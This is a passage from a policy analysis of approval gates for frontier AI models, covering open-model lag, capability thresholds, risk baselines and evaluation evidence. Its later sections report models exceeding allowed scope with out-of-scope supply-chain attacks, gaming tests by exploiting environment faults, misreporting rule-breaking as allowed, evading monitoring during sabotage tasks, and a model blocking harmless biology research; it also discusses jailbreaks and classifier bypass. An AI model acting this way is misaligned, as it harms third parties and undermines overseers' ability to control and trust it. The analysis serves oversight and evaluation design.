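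The strength of the argument depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, matched a closed model from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

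Newer figures point to a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models, many of them open, might fall nine months behind as the US tightens chip controls and developers defend against distillation. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, although poor service from companies hosting the open models may exaggerate its figures. No measurement has shown open models level with the frontier, and a joint British and American test reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* found K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

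So a gate can keep a new level of hacking ability out of general circulation for perhaps four to nine months. AISI calls this preparation time. Defenders who have the closed model can use it to find flaws in their software, fix them and get the fixes installed. Installation matters because a public fix can be turned into an attack before it reaches users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox fixes, at roughly $1,000 per working attack. A few months are useful to a browser maker that can update millions of computers in days.

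They are much less useful to a hospital with old equipment. Anthropic's framework warns that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. A delay also can't stop the open model from arriving, and that model may be far cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and estimates that the same run would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. These estimates cover cyber skills and general ability, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields, such as biology.

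Preparation time is wasted if defenders can't use the closed model. During the nineteen-day shutdown that followed the export-control order against Anthropic, the company's security partners lost access to Mythos 5, although some regained it after two weeks, while rivals could keep working. An approval procedure that gives vetted defenders early access makes better use of the same delay. It may also lengthen rivals' lag slightly, because they can't distil the model without being able to query it.

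The approval requirement should apply to foreign developers that offer a covered model in the country, and to cloud companies that host one for them. It can't stop someone from downloading the weights abroad. The US government was reported in July to prefer bans on specific Chinese models to a blanket ban (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). A ban couldn't stop those downloads either, and a criminal would ignore it.

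Restrictions can also lose AI developers business. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. The restrictions began only in June, so they can explain little of that fall, and lower prices probably explain more. But customers said the sudden shutdown made them want alternatives. According to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, five Democratic senators warned in August that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" could make Chinese models look more predictable. They wanted Congress to make testing permanent by law.

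## Which capabilities should count, and where should the thresholds lie?

Developers and lawmakers have largely settled on four classes of dangerous ability. Cyberattack covers finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and breaking into networks. The weapons class covers help with making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's wishes in ways people can't easily stop, for instance by sabotaging their work. Automated AI research means a model does the work of the people who build AI, which could make every other ability arrive sooner. Anthropic named all four in its June 2026 proposal for federal law, although it limited the weapons class to biology. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation instead of automated research.

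For two of the four classes, automated AI research and loss of control, a review before wider internal access matters more than one before public release. Automated AI research harms nobody directly, and most of the danger arises inside the company that uses the model. Loss of control depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, applies its threshold for loss of control to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Heron, the invented model with strong hacking skills, could stay below that threshold as a public chatbot and cross it when its developer, Larkfield, lets it run the code that trains its successor.

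### Adding a fifth class

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit rule for adding a class. OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Evaluators can measure the ability.
3. The harm could be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
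4. Nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, covered persuasion. The highest risk level in that category described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025. As it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The fifth criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because a manipulation campaign usually takes time and other people can respond to it.

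The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named dangers that meet all five criteria. He would have kept persuasion among them. This is a good objection to a company's internal watch list, since a risk that nobody can measure yet may still be large. It is a weaker objection to a legal approval requirement, because a developer can't contest a refusal based on an ability nobody knows how to measure.

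Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. OpenAI does cover manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with EU and Californian law.

If a government could refuse to approve a model for being persuasive, it would have a power over speech that the other capability classes don't give it. Officials could block a model because it argued well for a position they opposed. A statute would need a test that measured only the method of persuasion, regardless of subject, such as whether a model could deceive people into handing over passwords. Until someone develops a reliable test of that kind, persuasion should be studied but should not be grounds for refusal.

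Nuclear and radiological weapons are a stronger candidate. The harm is severe and irreversible, and the EU Code already requires signatories to address it. OpenAI still keeps them on its research list and says it would work with the US government on any response, since some of the information is classified. A government evaluator with access to that information could write a better test than a company could.

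### The developers' definitions

The table compares the thresholds in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's short names for its two weapons thresholds.

| Class | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, lower level | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
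| Chemical and biological weapons, upper level | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes an agent without human help | CB-2: replaces a scarce, world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | None |
| Cyberattack, lower level | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
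| Cyberattack, upper level | Critical: creates working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | None | None |
| AI research, lower level | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant to every researcher | None | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates |
| AI research, upper level | Critical: produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Automates the work of any AI research team at Google at comparable cost |

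The word "critical" alone has three meanings. OpenAI uses it for the higher of its two levels. Google DeepMind uses it for every threshold, including those that roughly match OpenAI's High. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 used it for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and whose risk Meta could not reduce enough in the planned deployment. Meta said it would stop developing such a model. It would not release a "high" model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, whereas a model that is High at OpenAI keeps that rating after launch, with safeguards in place. A statute that required approval for "critical" models without defining the term would therefore cover very different sets of models at different companies.

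xAI used another kind of threshold in its risk framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular honesty test. Those figures measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on. A highly dangerous model that usually refuses could pass, and a weak model that refuses nothing would fail.

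OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons definitions differ in whom the model has to help. OpenAI's Critical level begins when a model can help an expert develop a new agent. Anthropic's CB-2 assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets it if it could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists and the resulting weapon could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI has an alternative test, absent from CB-2, under which a model would reach Critical if it could use laboratory equipment to make even a known, regulated pathogen entirely on its own.

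Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities and wants the law to cover cyberattacks. Its launch post for Fable 5 also describes extensive classifiers against hacking requests. A company can guard against a risk without writing a threshold for it, but outsiders then have no threshold in the policy to check its decision against.

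The research thresholds are much further apart than they sound, because yearly gains multiply. To illustrate doubled progress, Anthropic takes a normal year to be one in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. Twice that pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9² = 81. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace, which on Anthropic's illustrative figures would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000, over a full year. OpenAI requires the acceleration to last only several months, but a model could still cross Anthropic's line long before it reached OpenAI's.

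### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by how much harm is too much. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled, because people care about harm and not test scores, but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

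Some current rules mix capability and risk thresholds. Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber levels are called capability levels but depend on "additional expected harm", a measure of risk. Anthropic's proposal for federal law uses a risk threshold without a number. It would let an agency act if a risk assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on.

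Heron can show what a number would involve. A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

added harm per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals, that each attempt has a 2% chance of success without Heron and a 7% chance with it, and that each success costs $20 million. Without safeguards, Heron adds 200 × 0.05 × $20 million = $200 million in expected damage a year.

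Heron's classifier lets through about one attack request in eight. If every criminal tried once and gave up, the added harm would fall to an eighth, or $25 million. But criminals can rephrase a request. If each tried ten times, with an independent one-in-eight chance each time, about 74% would get through (1 − (7/8)¹⁰), and the added harm would be about $147 million. Under a limit of $50 million a year, Larkfield could release Heron in the first case but not in the second, though the model and classifier are the same in both. Larkfield might get under the limit just by closing accounts quickly after a blocked request.

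The estimate also assumes that Heron attracts no new criminals. If the number of attempts rose to 300, there would be 21 successful attacks a year instead of the original 4. The added harm without safeguards would be 17 × $20 million, or $340 million.

For biological weapons, estimates of expected deaths can be too uncertain to be useful. Suppose there is one serious attempt every ten years, success would kill a million people, and a model adds one percentage point to the chance of success. The model then adds an expected 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. An expert who thought it added a tenth of a point would get 100 deaths, and one who thought it added five points would get 5,000. Attempts are so rare that experience offers little evidence about which estimate is right.

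This is the main reason most frameworks use capability thresholds as a stand-in. An evaluator can test in a few weeks whether Heron breaks into 10 of 20 simulated networks, but nobody can observe how many criminals will try to use it next year. But a capability score leaves out the number of attackers, the harm they would do and the safeguards against them. An authority can use the score to decide when to demand safeguards, though it must still make some judgement about risk to decide whether they are good enough.

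A lawmaker could follow Koessler et al. by putting the acceptable level of harm in the statute and leaving the capability tests to the agency. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to ultimately set risk thresholds. A company that sets its own threshold decides how much danger other people should accept from its product.

### Two models that crossed a threshold in 2026

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, its first model to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model, in tests led by experts, found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's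 definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the company does not explain how many. OpenAI either had more evidence than it described or interpreted the definition cautiously.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, had pointed out that OpenAI left the response to Critical abilities unspecified. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra while the finding was provisional. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, kept its largest planned run on hold and continued smaller training runs. The halt rule arguably did not apply yet, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out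 the threshold. A statute should specify which duties begin when a developer cannot rule out a threshold, since that uncertainty may last for weeks.

OpenAI announced in its September post that Astra had Critical abilities, and in the same post it set out the safeguards that such abilities require. The safeguards had to stop criminals from using the model and contain the model if it attacked something by itself. A developer that writes the standard after seeing the model can tailor it to that model. An authority would avoid suspicion of doing this if it published the safeguard requirements for each threshold before any model reached it.

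The release began on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else would get a version that refuses more requests and sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

Stronger safeguards may not always be able to offset stronger capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules. But the Critical release depends partly on monitoring, which became weaker in this respect as the model became more capable.

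Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it also released in September, had reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not CB-2. Under the company's policy, CB-1 requires classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, continual testing for jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. At CB-2, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. The finding therefore affected how closely Anthropic had to guard the model but did not stop its release.

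Anthropic did not wait for that distinction when it launched Fable 5 in June. It diverted most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers, the group that CB-2 describes. It acknowledged that this would block harmless research and planned to narrow the filter later.

Both Astra and Opus 5.5 crossed a threshold and went on sale. An authority that copied these frameworks would need to decide whether each model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate for the developer's proposed deployment. It would refuse approval only if the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

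With open weights, the two findings are nearly the same, because the safeguards don't last. The risk after release is close to the $200 million in the Heron example, whatever classifier Larkfield attaches. A capability threshold that only triggers safeguards when a model is hosted may have to prohibit publishing that model's weights.

### Dangerous compared with what?

The "added chance of success" in the formula depends on the baseline with which the evaluator compares the new model. For its High level for weapons, OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before public chatbots. For the specialists in CB-2, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Its policy sets no date for CB-1, and its Fable launch post describes dangerous help more loosely, as information or advice that attackers couldn't have received from other sources, such as search engines.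 A model that helps a novice exactly as much as the best models of 2023 did would increase the chance of success relative to OpenAI's baseline but not relative to Anthropic's 2023 example.

The baseline could also be whatever is already on the market, an approach called marginal risk. If anyone can download an open model that explains how to make a weapon, keeping an equally capable closed model off the market protects nobody and may deprive doctors and security teams of a useful tool. Anthropic made this kind of argument in June, when it replied to the export-control order by showing that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

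A moving baseline can drift. Suppose an authority refuses any model that adds more than three percentage points to a criminal's chance of success, and four developers release models one after another.

| Release | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Added over the models already available | Added over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
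| Third | 6% | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 8% | 10% | 2 points | 8 points |

All four models pass when the authority compares each one with what is already available. With 200 attempts a year and $20 million in harm per success, the four releases together add $320 million in harm a year, although none adds more than $80 million. If the authority had compared each model with no AI, it would have stopped the second, third and fourth. The moving baseline also rewards carelessness, because once one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, others can more easily do the same.

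A fixed baseline has a different weakness, which grows with time. Eventually every new model will be far more helpful than the tools of 2021, so all of them will cross the threshold and it will no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. An authority would then have to spend as much effort on a modest update as on a real advance.

The companies still allow marginal arguments but put conditions on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Anthropic has to report when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term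 Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Competition also changed what Anthropic promises to do at its thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. A law that applied the same threshold to every developer would remove much of that problem within one country, though not between countries.

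The authority could use both baselines. It would use a fixed, dated baseline to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and needed safeguards. A developer could then argue that a particular safeguard was pointless because the same help was freely available elsewhere. The authority should accept this argument only if it had tested the other source. It should also record the model's total risk against the fixed baseline alongside the marginal risk it adds to what is already available, so that rivals and the public could see how far the two figures had diverged.

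### Who may move a threshold?

Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company publishes each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

The list shows why thresholds change. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it decided that the capability level it first chose did not justify them. In May 2026 it revised its novel-weapons threshold to more closely match the danger it had in mind. Both changes may well have been improvements, and a threshold that nobody could correct would soon be useless.

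The threshold for automated research is harder to judge from outside. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, then clarified the new threshold's definition in April and revised it again in July.

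Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline so much that overall progress stays constant or slows. This applies even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools. Anthropic's reasons are that such a trend may simply continue and that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But a regulator can't tell whether the threshold has been met by examining a model. One model could meet it while an equally capable model does not, because the second arrived in a year when computing power was scarce.

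A company that can change its own capability thresholds as its models approach them will attract suspicion, even if its reasons are good. So could an agency that lowers a threshold just after a disfavoured company has applied. Anthropic proposes a yearly review of coverage criteria, with outside input and safeguards against excessive discretion. The same process would suit capability thresholds, with two additions. First, the agency should decide each application under the thresholds in force when the developer filed it. Second, it should be able to tighten a threshold immediately if a new danger appears, but the emergency change should expire after a fixed period unless the agency confirms it through the normal process.

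OpenAI has suggested common thresholds for the industry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed late in 2026 that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower figure means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of about 4.

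Perplexity would make a poor threshold for any of the four classes. It could give a rough picture of general progress, but it doesn't show whether a model is better at poetry or at breaking into networks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes further problems, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

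OpenAI's more promising idea is that the criteria for the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Astra's system card suggests that this ability can decline even while a model gets better at resisting jailbreaks and respecting security rules. An approval gate could apply the same criterion to all four classes, so that if evaluators could no longer follow a model's reasoning, the model would need stronger containment regardless of its measured skill at hacking or biology.

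## What evidence should the decision rest on?

An authority deciding on an application needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards, how well the safeguards work, and whether the model stays within its instructions. Evaluators can draw on six main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with set scoring | How a model compares with others on those tasks | Whether it can do real work outside them |
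| Expert red-teaming: specialists try freely to misuse the model | That a dangerous ability or weakness exists | How much the specialists missed |
| Simulated attack range: a model network to break into | That the model can carry out a whole attack | Whether it would succeed against live defenders |
| Human uplift trial: people work with and without the model | How much the model helps people like those in the trial | How much it would help more skilled or determined people |
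| Safeguard test: testers attack the protections | How often, or how quickly, known attacks get through | Attacks nobody has tried yet |
| Incident record: logs of harmful or unauthorised actions | What a model has done in real use | Incidents nobody noticed, and uses nobody has tried |

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, but they become less informative over time. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. A law with a 90% threshold would cover Astra if it used the old version and exempt it if it used the new one. The law therefore has to specify the version of the test, and the authority needs a supply of new tasks that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

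Attack ranges come closer to real work. AISI spent five months building one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. On 1 December it announced that two models had solved the range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

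Even this result has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

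### Why a failed test does not show inability

A model that completes a task can do it under those conditions, but a failure may not mean the model is incapable. The testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or unclear instructions, or they may have counted a refusal as a failure. The model may also have deliberately performed below its ability.

Time limits alone can reverse a result. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped every run after a day would have recorded failure in more than half of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, whereas AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it compared open and closed models on shorter hacking tasks. A low limit makes sense for short tasks, but AISI has found that raising the limit changes both measured ability and how fast AI seems to be advancing.

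Conclusions drawn from a model's failures can also become outdated quickly. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, the model broke into AISI's hardened network. The targets were different, so Irregular may have been right about its own, but an authority that had treated the September finding as a general limit on the model would have been wrong.

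A finding that a model lacks an ability needs evidence about the testing as well as the score. Evaluators should show that more time, better tools and further attempts no longer raise the score, and that the same set-up gets good results from a model known to have the ability. They should also leave a margin for methods they missed. OpenAI can improve a set-up for its own model more easily than an outsider can, which is a reason to require developers to hand over their best tools along with the model.

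Testers also need more access than a customer gets. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a setup guide (METR, 2026). An authority would also need to see logs of internal incidents. METR believes that without deep access to a company's internal systems, it is impossible to check before deployment whether a model is learning to evade monitoring.

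### What a small number of runs can show

Suppose that Heron breaks into a simulated network in three runs out of ten. Its measured success rate is 30%, but its true rate, the share of runs in which it would succeed over a very long series, could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if the experiment were repeated many times, ranges calculated the same way would include the true rate at least 95% of the time.

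Real tests are often this small. On an earlier AISI cyber range, GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

The same uncertainty affects Heron's determination. The threshold was 10 of 20 networks, and the evaluator first counted break-ins on 14, later corrected to 11. If the law means a score above 10 on this test, Heron exceeds the threshold with either count. If it means that Heron can break into more than half of all networks of this kind, neither count proves it with 95% confidence, because both intervals extend below 50% (46% to 88% for 14 networks and 32% to 77% for 11). More runs on the same 20 networks would help only a little, because they would not test Heron on other networks.

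Safeguard tests have the opposite problem, since the best result is no failures at all. Suppose testers attack Heron's repaired classifier 300 times and it blocks every attack. If it let through 1% of attacks, it would block all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives this 95% limit approximately. To be 99% confident of the same limit, they would need about 460 clean trials.

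A 1% failure rate is still high for a public service. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the company. A company that closes accounts after a few blocked requests may stop an attacker before 100 tries, but a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safeguards, may work every time once someone finds it.

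A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were tested. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement against those attacks. AISI also measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to the effort a real attack takes. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but AISI's testers still found a way around every system.

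### Measuring how much a model helps people

For biological weapons, an authority often needs to know how much a model helps a person, which can't be measured by testing the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised laboratory trial of this question so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

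The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI either cutting novices' chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

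The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is roughly four times the size of this trial.

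The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a registered result. If a statute set its threshold at doubling a novice's chances, the trial could not show whether the models had crossed it.

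Novices gained much more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, where access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also demands manual skill, which may be why both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A computer test may therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. But many participants in the trial made limited use of the AI, and 40% of the group given AI never uploaded an image, so the trial may understate what someone better at using AI could do.

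Trials of this kind are too slow for a 30-day review. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. An authority could instead run such trials continuously and use them to check whether its faster tests predict results in real laboratory work.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. It gives the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

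In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In some runs the model exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. METR could treat those runs in three ways:

| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
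| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the runs removed all the data for several long tasks, so METR had little left to estimate from. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol.

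If a law set the threshold at 24 hours, Sol would fall below it by the first method and above it by the other two. The right method depends on what the law is meant to measure. Counting the runs as failures makes sense for judging whether a company can rely on the model to do honest work. But it may understate the danger, because finding and exploiting a fault is also a skill, though not the one the task was meant to test.

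METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an authority reviewing that conclusion would need to see those scores. A wide interval can still support a decision when all of it lies below the level of concern. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

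Test conditions can matter as much as scoring. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it a security exercise in a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

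The 29.2% figure is good evidence that the behaviour exists and that the safeguards are needed, but it is not an estimate of how often customers would see it in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block it. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

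OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order from the independent test. In OpenAI's test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, which appeared only in the system card. A developer applying for approval should have to submit every relevant result, including unfavourable ones.

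The authority should also ask for counts as well as percentages. Rates of 29.2% and 6.3% could come from 14 and 3 runs out of 48, or from 28 and 6 out of 96, and chance would affect the larger test's results much less.

### Models that recognise or game tests

Rule-breaking is common among models other than Sol. AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in 2026, and all of them sometimes tried to get around the rules. The Decoder reported rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking a model afterward whether it broke the rules is unreliable, because AISI found that models that admitted such an action often described it as allowed. Evaluators therefore have to inspect the runs before they trust a high score.

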